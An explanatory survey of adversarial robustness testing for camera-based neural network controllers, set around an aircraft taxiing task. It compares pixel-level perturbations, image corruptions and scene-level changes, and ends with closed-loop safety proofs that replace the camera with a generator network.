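# Local and meaningful adversarial perturbations for neural network controllers in closed-loop systems

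## Neural network controllers and the ways of disturbing them

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions, such as a steering angle, a brake pressure or the movement of a joint. Engineers have built controllers for cars, aircraft and robot arms around neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to examples. The networks discussed here take camera images as input. The same stretch of tarmac looks different at noon and at dusk, under cloud, after rain, or with tyre marks across the centreline, and nobody can train a network on every version.

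To find out where such a machine fails, researchers disturb what the network receives and watch what the machine does. A disturbance is adversarial if a person or a search algorithm chose it for the damage it does, rather than at random. The same disturbance can also occur without an attacker, for example when the sun is at an unlucky angle. Two lines of research are easy to confuse because both are called robustness testing. One, which grew out of image classification, changes the pixels of a picture by amounts too small to notice. The other changes the scene itself, within the limits of what could happen on a real road or runway.

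### The closed loop

Write x(t) for the state of the machine at time t: where it is and which way it points. Write e for the environment settings, meaning everything about the scene that affects the picture and that the machine does not control, such as the height of the sun, the cloud cover and the paint on the ground. The camera turns the two into an image, g(x(t), e). The controller π turns the image into an action,

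u(t) = π(g(x(t), e)),

and the physics of the machine, f, turn the present state and the action into the next state,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

The new state produces a new image, the new image produces a new action, and the cycle repeats. This is called a closed loop, and one execution from a starting state to an end is called a run. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) uses the same recursion, with s for the state and a for the action; other papers use different letters.

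In a closed loop, a wrong action changes where the machine is at the next moment, and therefore the next image its controller receives. An image classifier working through a folder of photographs has no such loop, so mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next.

Of the functions above, g is the hardest to model. For a slow vehicle, f can be written in two lines, and researchers already have π, but nobody has a formula for what a camera records on a wet runway in the afternoon. Researchers have to use a simulator that draws the scene, a second network that imitates the camera, or a real camera. Katz and colleagues also point out that a range of positions and headings is easy to write down, but specifying the range of possible images would mean defining, pixel by pixel, every image that looks like a runway.

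Holding e fixed during a run is a simplification. It matters little for sunlight over thirty seconds. If other vehicles are nearby, it matters more, and their positions should be part of the state.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Many studies of these loops share a task that goes back to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. An aircraft must follow the centreline of a runway, guided only by a camera on its right wing. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates this task in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, and the camera delivers one image per second. The software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the image to greyscale, divides it into 128 boxes and averages the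 16 brightest pixels in each. It then shifts the resulting 8 × 16 grey values up or down until their average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A network with three hidden layers and only 32 units estimates two numbers from this image: d, the distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A simple law then turns both into a rudder command:

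r = 0.015d + 0.008θ.

The controller π is the network and the law together, although several papers reserve the word "controller" for the law.

Katz and colleagues give the equations of motion, and with them anyone can follow the loop by hand. Per time step Δt,

d(t+1) = d(t) + vΔt sin θ(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v/L)Δt tan φ(t),

where v is the speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between front and back wheels (5 metres) and φ the steering angle. Their steering law is φ = −0.74d − 0.44θ; the gains differ from the rudder law above, and so does the quantity that they command. Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres off the centreline and points 5° further away from it, and the network estimates both correctly. The law gives a steering angle of about −3.7°. One second later the aircraft is 2.4 metres off, since it was still pointing outwards, but the heading error has dropped to 1.3°. After another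 second the offset is just under 2.6 metres, the heading error is −1.1°, and the aircraft is on its way back.

The steering law works as long as d and θ are roughly right, and in ordinary conditions they are. Julian and colleagues ran 100 simulations in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres off the centreline and up to 20° askew. After 20 seconds every aircraft was within about a metre of the centreline.

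Later papers on the taxiing task do not all test this network, and a weakness in one network need not exist in another. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network with around 100 layers and more than two million parameters, which takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Its steering law also uses the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) starts with a version of TaxiNet from Boeing. The Boeing team at first did not tell the testers which images it had trained the network on, so that they could not guess where the training data had gaps. The network in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) takes colour images of 240 × 320 pixels and assigns the aircraft to one of five ranges of distance and one of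 three ranges of heading, rather than outputting values in metres and degrees.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) replaces the camera too, using a single seven-layer network to imitate both the image and the controller's response to it. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) traces some failures of its version to the camera being mounted on the right wing, which makes the view differ between the two sides of the centreline. A result about "TaxiNet" is therefore specific to the network, camera model and steering law used.

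### Three places where a disturbance can enter

Between the scene and the action there are three points at which a tester can interfere.

| Place | Name | What the controller receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Local perturbation | g(x(t), e) + δ | Every grey value moves by at most 3% of the scale |
| Finished image | Image corruption | c(g(x(t), e)) | Blur, added brightness, synthetic fog |
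| Scene | Environment perturbation | g(x(t), e′) | A lower sun, heavier cloud, worn markings |

A local perturbation δ is a list of small numbers, one per pixel, that the tester adds to the image. The numbers don't have to represent anything meaningful, and when displayed as a picture they usually look like static.

An image corruption c transforms the whole picture after the camera has taken it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the best-known collection, with 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) at five levels of severity each. The paper also distinguishes corruption robustness from the local measure, adversarial robustness. A network can do well on one and badly on the other. Corruption robustness is the average share of correct answers over corruptions that approximate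 what occurs in practice and are not tailored to the network under test. Adversarial robustness in the usual sense is a minimum, the share of answers that remain correct under the worst small δ.

Corruptions are easy to apply because they need only a set of images, but they have limits. The synthetic fog in this collection is a random cloud pattern laid over a photograph. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a marking would become clearer as the aircraft rolled towards it.

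An environment perturbation avoids this because the tester changes only e, and g still produces the images. Fremont and colleagues varied the time of day, the cloud type (six options from clear to stormy) and the amount of rain. They also varied the aircraft's starting position and orientation, which belong to x(0) rather than e. The simulator then rendered every image in the run, so if the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway, the shadow appears in each frame where the aircraft's position and the sun's height would put it.

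The effect of a brightness change depends on where it enters the system. If the same amount is added to every pixel of the runway image, the controller of Julian and colleagues gives the same rudder command as before, unless some pixels were already at full white, because its software resets the average pixel value to 0.5. Moving the sun can raise the overall brightness by the same amount, but it also moves the shadows, and resetting the average does not remove the shadows.

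A perturbation is meaningful, or semantic, if someone can describe it in terms of the world and it could occur there. Environment perturbations are the clear example, and image corruptions approximate them. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) argues that designers should look for failures among semantic changes first, but that arbitrary pixel changes remain worth considering where security is the concern. The latter point seems right, because someone who has broken into the software between camera and network can write any δ.

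### Small changes to pixels

The usual way of making "small" precise is a bound on the largest change to any pixel,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ δmax.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, δmax = 0.03 lets each pixel change by up to 3% of the scale, or between seven and eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. Other bounds limit a total over all the pixels, such as the sum of the absolute changes (‖δ‖₁) or the square root of the sum of their squares (‖δ‖₂). Under a limit on the sum, a few pixels may change drastically if the rest stay the same.

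Julian and colleagues use the first bound to define local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image if no δ within the bound shifts its output by more than some tolerance ε. This definition covers one image and one output, and it establishes little about a whole run.

Interest in such perturbations began with image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that networks misclassify pictures after changes that people can hardly detect. The effect was no quirk of a single training run either: as Szegedy and colleagues observed, the same perturbation can also fool a second network that learned from different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then supplied a quick way of computing one, the fast gradient sign method:

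δ = δmax · sign(∇J).

J is the network's loss, which grows as its output gets worse, and ∇J gives the effect of each pixel on J. The method changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in whichever direction increases J.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a crude step works by considering a linear function of n pixels whose weights have average size m. If every pixel changes by δmax in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output changes by δmax · m · n. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though the bound on each pixel stays the same. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to apply to them too. With δmax = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. The growth with n also helps explain why Julian and colleagues shrank their runway image to 128 numbers, partly in the hope of limiting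 the effect of small pixel changes.

The method reached controllers in 2017, when *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied it to networks that had learned to play four Atari video games by reinforcement learning. (In this literature, a policy is a rule that selects actions, which makes it a controller.) A game frame has no correct label from which to compute a loss, so they treated the action the network rated highest as correct and pushed the output away from it. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. That is less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image, and after conversion to that format the altered frame is identical to the original. It is hard to name anything in front of a camera that would correspond to such a change. When they instead limited the total change across all pixels, the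 attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one, which a person could at least describe.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017), working independently on Pong, compared the gradient method with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, while gradient perturbations succeeded at far lower levels. They also studied when to disturb the frames, a question that doesn't arise when classifying single photographs. Disturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective. Computing a new δ every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. Disturbing only the frames in which the network predicted that it would score soon was also very effective, with about 120 disturbed frames per game.

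In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) found that game-playing networks trained to withstand bounded perturbations are still highly sensitive to changes in some directions, and that these directions fluctuate more over time than in networks with ordinary training.

### Specifications and two levels of failure

In Pong, the score measures how well a game went. For a vehicle, someone has to define failure with a specification, which is a precise requirement on a whole run. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Fremont and colleagues wrote this requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a given time. They weakened it for runs that start up to 8 metres off the centreline, because a run starting more than 1.5 metres away would fail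 at once. In these runs, the aircraft has 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and must then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds.

Specifications for the taxiing task differ between papers, as do the networks. Julian and colleagues count a run as a failure only if the aircraft gets more than 10 metres from the centre. A run that drifts 5 metres off passes their test but fails Boeing's, so failure counts from different papers cannot be directly compared.

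Pass or fail is too coarse for a search, which needs to know whether it is getting warmer. Testers therefore compute a robustness value ρ, which says how far a run is from violating the specification. For the 1.5-metre rule it is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |d(t)|).

A run that strays at most 1.2 metres has ρ = 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres has ρ = −2.5. A run satisfies the rule if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative, so a search can look for environment settings that lower ρ. Calling ρ "robustness" can be confusing, because local robustness is a property of a network around one image, while ρ belongs to a run of the whole system.

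A component-level failure is a wrong output of the network on some input, and a system-level failure is a run that violates the specification. Dreossi and colleagues explain the difference with an automatic emergency brake that uses a network to detect obstacles in camera images. The specification requires that the car never come within 2 metres of an obstacle. They moved another car around in synthetic images and changed the brightness, and the network misclassified some of the images. In one, the other car was too far away to be a hazard, so the mistake was harmless. In another, it was close by and slightly on the wrong side of the road, where the same kind of mistake could lead to a violation.

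To tell such cases apart, they first analyse the system twice, once as if the network were always right and once as if it were always wrong, and note in which environments the specification holds each time. The network's mistakes can matter only where the car is safe in the first analysis and unsafe in the second, so they search for misclassified images only in those environments. They then feed each such image back into the analysis of the whole system to see whether it leads to a violation.

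Judging whether a network's distance estimate is wrong requires a tolerance. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls the taxiing network perfect if its estimate equals the true state, a standard that no trained network meets on every image. If a tester allows an error of 1 metre and the network overestimates d by 3 metres in a single frame, that is a component-level failure. Under the steering law of Katz and colleagues, this error changes the steering angle by 2.2°, and one second later the aircraft points about 2.2° off its intended heading. The law steers it back if the following estimates are good. Errors within the tolerance don't count as component-level failures, but they can recur in frame after frame of the same run.

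## Why a small change to one image says little about a whole run

There are four reasons to doubt that local robustness around one image carries over to a whole run. First, ordinary changes to a scene exceed the bound δmax. Second, a camera would never produce most of the images within the bound. Third, real disturbances last for many frames. Fourth, a network error does not necessarily make the aircraft fail. Each of these arguments has exceptions, and the pixel bound is the right tool for some purposes.

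### The size of ordinary changes

If a 100 × 100 pixel image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 100 pixels from white to black. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), each of those pixels changes by 1, about 33 times a bound of 0.03. A camera bracket that flexes by a fraction of a degree produces changes of this kind.

Widening the bound enough to allow the shifted edge would leave the network nothing to recognise. At δmax = 0.5 a tester can already turn every image into the same flat grey, and at δmax = 1 any image into any other. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that images at equal distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously different. They add that a one-pixel shift is subtle to people but, for most images,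 large under any of the usual bounds. The plain edge is an exception, because the absolute changes from shifting it add up to 100, whereas changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.03 gives a total of 300. The claim does hold for photographs of tarmac and grass, which have edges nearly everywhere. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) starts from the same observation about small rotations and shifts, and searches over the angle and the shift directly. There are so few parameters that a tester can try a grid of combinations.

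The bound can also be too loose. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a change with a small norm can remove an important edge. Suppose a worn centreline is only 0.05 brighter than the tarmac around it. With δmax = 0.03, a tester can darken the paint and lighten the tarmac until the line is gone. A network that still gives the same d passes the local test, but it's not clear that d should stay the same without the line.

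The size of the change shows that a local guarantee doesn't cover the shifted edge, but not whether the shift does any harm. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) measured the effect on image-recognition networks by shifting images one pixel in a way that imitates a slight turn of the camera. For about 40% of the test images, this significantly changed the representation (the list of numbers the network uses to describe an image) in leading models of the time. Some networks are designed to be robust to cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, but realistic shifts still fooled them in 11% of cases. The paper also proposes a remedy that brought the rate for the leading models below 5% and lowered their accuracy by 1%.

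For the taxiing network of Julian and colleagues, the effect of a one-pixel shift depends on where the line is. The software divides the image into boxes of 16 × 16 pixels and gives each box the average value of its 16 brightest pixels. Suppose the image contains a vertical white line one pixel wide. Every box that the line crosses from top to bottom contains 16 white pixels, so it comes out white wherever the line is within it. Shifting the line sideways therefore changes nothing until it enters the next box. Then the box it left changes from white to the grey of the tarmac, and the box it entered changes from grey to white.

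Robustness to small changes might carry over to large ones, in which case the size argument would matter less. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. At each training step, they computed a harmful δ within a bound and trained the network on the altered image. They then tested the network on the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. On a set of 32 × 32 pictures, accuracy under these corruptions was 74.6% after ordinary training and 82.7% after adversarial training with δmax = 1/255. Some robustness therefore carries over, even to much larger changes. In a version of the experiment that limited the root of the summed squares of δ, the corruptions were about ten times larger than the training bound.

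Training with the usual perturbation bound of 8/255 (about 0.03) gave only 73.8% accuracy on corrupted images, so the network with the most local robustness was not the one that handled corruptions best. On larger images from 100 categories, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, from 47.5% to 47.7%. Every method that Kireev and colleagues compared did worse than ordinary training on contrast changes and on fog, which a taxiing aircraft might encounter.

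In a harsher test, Gilmer and colleagues found that robustness to small changes did not carry over at all to other kinds of change. They took a handwritten-digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and altered only the background more than two pixels from the digit. The digits remained readable, but the attack succeeded on every image. When they instead drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, they needed a median of six tries to find an error.

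### Images that no camera would record

A colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 levels. As Dreossi and colleagues note, this gives 256^(1000×600×3) possible images, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. Their braking example varies only the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness. With 100 settings for each of these three parameters, there are a million possible images.

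Even with the bound δmax = 0.03, each pixel value can take 15 levels, or fewer near the ends of the scale. This allows up to 15^1,800,000 pixel combinations, a number with over 2.1 million digits. Three scene parameters give only a million combinations. Real scenes vary in more ways, but ten more parameters with 100 settings each would add only 20 digits to that number.

Camera noise complicates this comparison. Every sensor adds a little random error to each pixel, so faint static is plausible and some of those images do occur. What doesn't occur by chance is static in which every pixel moves in the direction that hurts. In a linear function, a chosen pattern moves the output by δmax · m · n. With random signs most contributions cancel, and if all weights have size m the typical change is only

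δmax · m · √n.

The chosen pattern is stronger by a factor of √n, which is 11 for a runway image of 128 numbers and more than 1,300 for the colour image above.

Julian and colleagues compared two ways of choosing perturbations over complete runs. In the first, a verification tool computed, for each frame, the δ within 0.035 that changed the rudder command most, and the aircraft went more than 10 metres off the centreline. In the second, they drew 5,000 random perturbations per frame and used the most effective one, and the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

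The share of images on which a model errs measures only how often it errs by accident. In the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, co-author Ian Goodfellow gives the dissenting view that this share is mostly irrelevant to security. The fast gradient sign method picks out a set of points with zero volume, yet an attacker who uses it on an undefended network will nearly always find an error.

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested whether plausible changes to a scene could fool image classifiers. They used a renderer, software that computes an image from a description of a three-dimensional scene, and attacked the classifiers through both the pixels and the scene. Against the ResNet-34 network, pixel changes succeeded in 99.57% of cases, changes to the lighting in 14.16% and changes to the material in 3.43%. Changes to the surface normals, the directions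 in which the surface faces at each point, succeeded in 88.41%. This attack can alter the direction at every position in the image, so it has nearly as much freedom as a pixel attack, and it is hard to imagine weather causing such changes. With a second renderer, attacks on ResNet-34 through 14 ordinary scene parameters, such as the object's rotation and colour, succeeded in 6 of 102 cases, while pixel attacks succeeded in all 102.

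Zeng and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting from images that pixel attacks had altered and searching for lighting, material and surface normals that would produce the same picture. AlexNet, an older network, still gave the wrong label in only 8 cases and returned to the right answer in the vast majority. The search may have missed solutions, and they say that a better optimiser would find more attacks that work by changing the scene.

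The low success rates do not show that networks are reliable in real scenes. Zeng and colleagues kept the change to the image small so that they could compare the two kinds of attack fairly, but sun and rain can change an image by more. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), where objects could turn freely, a rotation of as little as 8.02° could make a classifier mislabel an object it had previously labelled correctly.

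Someone can bring a pixel pattern into the physical world by printing it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an experiment in which people printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and passed the photos to a classifier. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a large portion of the images still fooled the classifier, especially those made with the fast gradient sign method, even though nobody controlled the angle or the lighting. But a printout in front of a camera is an object in the scene, so the local perturbation has become an environment perturbation. Someone also had to compute and print the pattern, and nothing in the experiment suggests that dirt or shadow would form one like it.

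### Disturbances that last

Let d again be the distance from the centreline in metres, and suppose that at every step the controller removes a tenth of the offset that the network estimates. If the estimate is wrong by up to 1 metre, the aircraft follows

d(t+1) = 0.9 d(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1,

where w is the part of the movement due to the error. The same limit applies to every frame, but the result depends heavily on how w varies over time.

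If w is always 0.1, d approaches the value at which the correction and the push cancel, which is the solution of d = 0.9d + 0.1, or 1.0. This is because a network that is always wrong by 1 metre steers the aircraft to a line 1 metre from the right one. If w alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, each push undoes most of the last, and d swings between about 0.05 and −0.05. If w is independent noise, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, its variance is 0.1²/3 ≈ 0.0033. The variance V of d then settles where V = 0.81V + 0.0033, which gives d a standard deviation of 0.13.

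The closer the factor is to 1, the more slowly the controller corrects and the more the timing matters.

| Factor | Offset under constant w = 0.1 | Offset under alternating w | Standard deviation under random w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Most environment perturbations resemble the constant case. A low sun or a camera that has slipped in its mount affects the images for the rest of the run. Some perturbations are shorter. When the factor is 0.9, a shadow that spoils four frames in a row raises d to 0.34, and then the aircraft recovers. Pixel noise resembles the random case because it is different in every frame. Finding little deviation when random noise is added to the images is therefore almost no evidence about how far a low sun would make the aircraft deviate.

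A worst-case bound on each frame is better than that, because it allows every sequence, the constant one included. For any factor a between 0 and 1, whatever the timing, an aircraft that starts on the centreline never gets further away than

wmax/(1 − a).

The per-frame result is useful here only together with the factor, which comes from the dynamics and cannot be found by testing single images.

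With a factor above 1, this limit disappears. Suppose that over some stretch of runway the network gets the sign of d wrong, so the controller adds a tenth of the offset at each step instead of removing it. The factor is then 1.1. A constant w of 0.1 takes the aircraft past 10 metres at step 26. The alternating w does so at step 57, and a single push of 0.1 at the first step, with no disturbance afterwards, does so at step 50. Making the single push ten times smaller delays this by only 24 steps. However small the bound, the aircraft leaves the runway unless the pushes happen to counteract the growth or the stretch ends first.

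Nor is a steady push always the worst. A controller that overcorrects can carry the aircraft to the other side of the centreline at every step, which corresponds to a factor of −0.9. The first two results then change places: a constant w leaves d near 0.05 and an alternating w drives the swings up to 1.0. Vehicles usually swing more slowly, because steering changes the heading first and only then the offset. A simple model of this is

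d(t+1) = 1.27 d(t) − 0.81 d(t−1) + w(t).

When undisturbed, this system swings across the centreline and back about once every eight steps, and the swing shrinks by a tenth at each step. A constant w of 0.1 moves the aircraft by only 0.19, and a w that changes sign at every step moves it by 0.03. But a smooth wave with the same peak of 0.1 and a period of eight steps produces swings of 0.74, because it always pushes in the direction the aircraft is already moving.

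In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, whether a Cessna stayed on the taxiway depended on both the size and the order of the perturbations. With δmax = 0.04, perturbations that always turned the aircraft left were enough to take it off the taxiway. With δmax = 0.035 they were not, so a tester who tried only these would have passed the controller. But a search over sequences found a failure at 0.035, in which the perturbations first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the search could also use weaker perturbations, the aircraft swung across the centreline "like a pendulum" until it left the taxiway.

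### Harmless errors and accurate failures

With the factor of 0.9, if the network is wrong by 10 metres in one frame and right in all others, the error moves the aircraft by 1 metre, and less than half a metre of that is left seven steps later. If the network is instead wrong by 2 metres in every frame, always in the same direction, the offset approaches 2 metres and passes Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres at step 14.

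If a tester allows an error of 3 metres per frame, the first run has a component-level failure even though it meets the specification, and the second has none even though it violates the specification. No other tolerance classifies both runs correctly, because one below 2 metres fails both and one above 10 metres passes both.

Local perturbations can cause large errors without causing a failure. At the start of the run that Julian and colleagues found at a perturbation strength of 0.035, the perturbation moved the rudder command by 0.18, which under their steering law equals an error of 12 metres in d. Yet pushing the command in one direction at that strength in every frame did not take the aircraft 10 metres from the centreline. Julian and colleagues conclude that testing robustness around stored images can show that a network is oversensitive, but cannot determine how much perturbation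 the aircraft can safely tolerate.

A network can be locally robust and still be useless. One that outputs d = 0 and θ = 0 for every image is robust for any δmax with ε = 0, but its output is always zero, so the controller never steers. The factor in the loop is then 1, and any steady drift, however small, eventually takes the aircraft off the runway.

Single-frame errors still matter. If a network makes none on the images of a run, no network errors can accumulate over that run. An engineer who wants to repair the network also needs to know which images it gets wrong. A supplier that sells a network without knowing which vehicle it will steer can measure only single-frame errors.

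### The case for semantic changes

In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues proposed a research programme based on these objections. They would search a set of meaningful changes, which they call a semantic modification space, instead of a set of pixel changes, and judge the outcome by a specification of the whole system. They also want to train networks on the system-level failures that the search finds, and to give the rest of the system the network's confidence in each answer.

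Arbitrary pixel changes keep a place in the programme for the sake of security, but with lower priority.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, puts local and semantic tests into a common form. The tester starts from an input x and looks for an x* that meets three conditions: x* belongs to a set of admissible inputs, its distance from x is within some limit, and it changes the behaviour in the way the tester wants. In a local test, the admissible inputs are all images with legal pixel values, the distance is ‖x* − x‖∞, and the change in behaviour is a different output. In a semantic test, the tester searches a space S of scene descriptions, and a renderer R turns each description into an image. Distance is then measured between scenes, and a scene counts as adversarial only if the whole system violates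 its specification in it.

The first two arguments, size and plausibility, are reasons to choose a different set of inputs and a different distance. The other two are reasons to change the third condition. A tester can make either change without the other. For example, Julian and colleagues kept pixel perturbations but judged whole runs, while Zeng and colleagues varied scenes but judged single images.

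Unlike pixel bounds, a semantic space requires someone to think of its parameters, and a search that finds no failures covers only those parameters. For example, a search over a car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness will never find a failure that needs rain. The search also relies on the renderer to draw each scene as a camera would record it, and on a model of how the vehicle moves, so a failure in the simulator may not happen on the road.

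### The case for pixel bounds

A per-pixel bound fits sensor noise better than any other disturbance, but the bound must be much larger than the typical noise. If the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, a bound of 0.03 contains 99.7% of the values. But all 128 values of a small image stay within that bound only about 71% of the time, and in an image with 1.8 million values, some practically always fall outside it. With a standard deviation of 0.005, all 1.8 million values stay within the same bound in more than 99% of images.

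The usual security example is an attacker with access to the software between camera and network, but a small bound fits this case less well than it seems. Such an attacker can substitute any image, including one taken 3 metres further to the left, which looks normal and lies far outside any small bound. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. In the standard example of the altered stop sign, it's easier to knock the sign over. They grant that a less visible change may go undetected for longer or be easier to deny. Where a monitor compares successive frames and raises an alarm at sudden jumps, a bound on δ may describe quite well which changes an intruder can make undetected.

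Pixel bounds are also convenient because one backward pass through the network gives the effect of all 1.8 million values on the loss. For a renderer that doesn't supply derivatives, Zeng and colleagues had to estimate each parameter's effect by rendering the scene twice, with the parameter slightly higher and slightly lower. A run-level search needs even more computation because every trial is a simulation of many frames.

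If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the altered image keeps the original's label, and nobody has to inspect it. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. They say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem and hoped its solution would generalise. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls the norm-bounded problem the drosophila of adversarial machine learning, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but not a model of real security problems. Label propagation is less useful for controllers than for photographs, because a simulator already provides the true d and θ for every scene it draws.

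The best reason to use bounds is that they allow proofs. Suppose the disturbance stays within δmax, and a verification tool shows that it can't move the estimate of d by more than half a metre. If the network is otherwise accurate and the factor is 0.9, then |w| ≤ 0.05, and an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays within half a metre of it under every sequence of disturbances. No amount of testing can guarantee this. But the tool must prove the limit on the estimate around every image the camera might take during the run, and a proof for a thousand stored images doesn't cover a new one taken half a metre further on.

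## Proofs about systems that steer by camera

To prove that an aircraft never leaves the runway, a tool has to account for every image the camera might take along the way, and no complete list of those images exists. Several groups have obtained proofs, or something close to them, by replacing the camera with something they can analyse. The usefulness of each result depends on the replacement.

### What such a proof claims

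Let X(0) be the set of starting states, E the set of environment settings, and U the set of unsafe states, such as all positions off the runway. One step later, the machine can be in any state of the set

X(t+1) = { f(x, π(g(x, e))) : x in X(t), e in E }.

A closed-loop proof shows that, up to some final time, none of the sets X(0), X(1), … overlaps U. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, contrasts this with a rule about single outputs. For example, a collision-avoidance system might have to command a descent whenever the other aircraft is above and both are flying level. It is hard to write such a rule for every way two aircraft can approach each other, whereas the closed-loop requirement is that they don't collide.

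In this formula, e may take a new value at every step, so the proof covers every sequence of disturbances, including ones that cannot occur, such as the sun jumping to a new position in the sky twenty times a second. As a result, a system that is safe in practice may be impossible to prove safe.

The sets usually contain infinitely many states and have awkward shapes, so tools compute larger, simpler sets that are certain to contain them. This is called overapproximation. If the larger set doesn't overlap U, neither does the true one, but if it does, the result is inconclusive.

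For a controller that receives d and θ directly, a tool can divide the states into a 128 × 128 grid and examine all 16,384 cells. If the input is instead a runway image of 128 pixels, splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2^128 cells, a 39-digit number that is far too large to examine. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, explain how to avoid this problem by replacing the camera with a network that generates the images. In their driving example, the images the network can produce for a car 5 metres ahead form a precise set that tools can work with.

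### A network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues introduced this substitution for the taxiing aircraft. They collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of runway, at offsets of up to 11 metres and heading errors of up to 30°. They used these images to train a generator G, a network that takes d, θ and two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, and outputs an 8 × 16 runway image. The latent variables represent whatever else changes the image, mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

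The generator is trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator can't tell apart from them. The resulting generator had a structure that most verification tools can't handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy its output. They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it appeared to produce only views of the gaps between dashes, so a proof based on it would have had little bearing on an aircraft with a dash in front of it.

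The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be joined into a single network,

u = π(G(d, θ, z₁, z₂)),

which has four inputs instead of 128. For each of the 16,384 cells, a verification tool then computes the smallest and largest steering angle that this network can output, for any state in the cell and any latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. (The training range was −1 to 1, but images near its ends contained artefacts.)

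The last step is to work out where the aircraft can go from each cell. In one cell, d is between 1.89 and 2.06 metres and θ is between 4.69° and 5.16°. If the network's estimates are exact, the steering law gives angles between −3.8° and −3.5°. The tool then combines the extremes. For example, it adds the largest outward movement to the largest d and applies the strongest steering to the smallest θ. One second later, d is between 2.30 and 2.51 metres and θ is between 0.9° and 1.7°. This rectangle overlaps six cells, and the tool counts all six as reachable.

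To find the safe starting cells, Katz and colleagues mark every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline, then repeatedly mark any cell from which a marked one is reachable, until there are no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway. The unmarked cells cover every offset within the runway's edges, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive for the other cells on the runway, which are those near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

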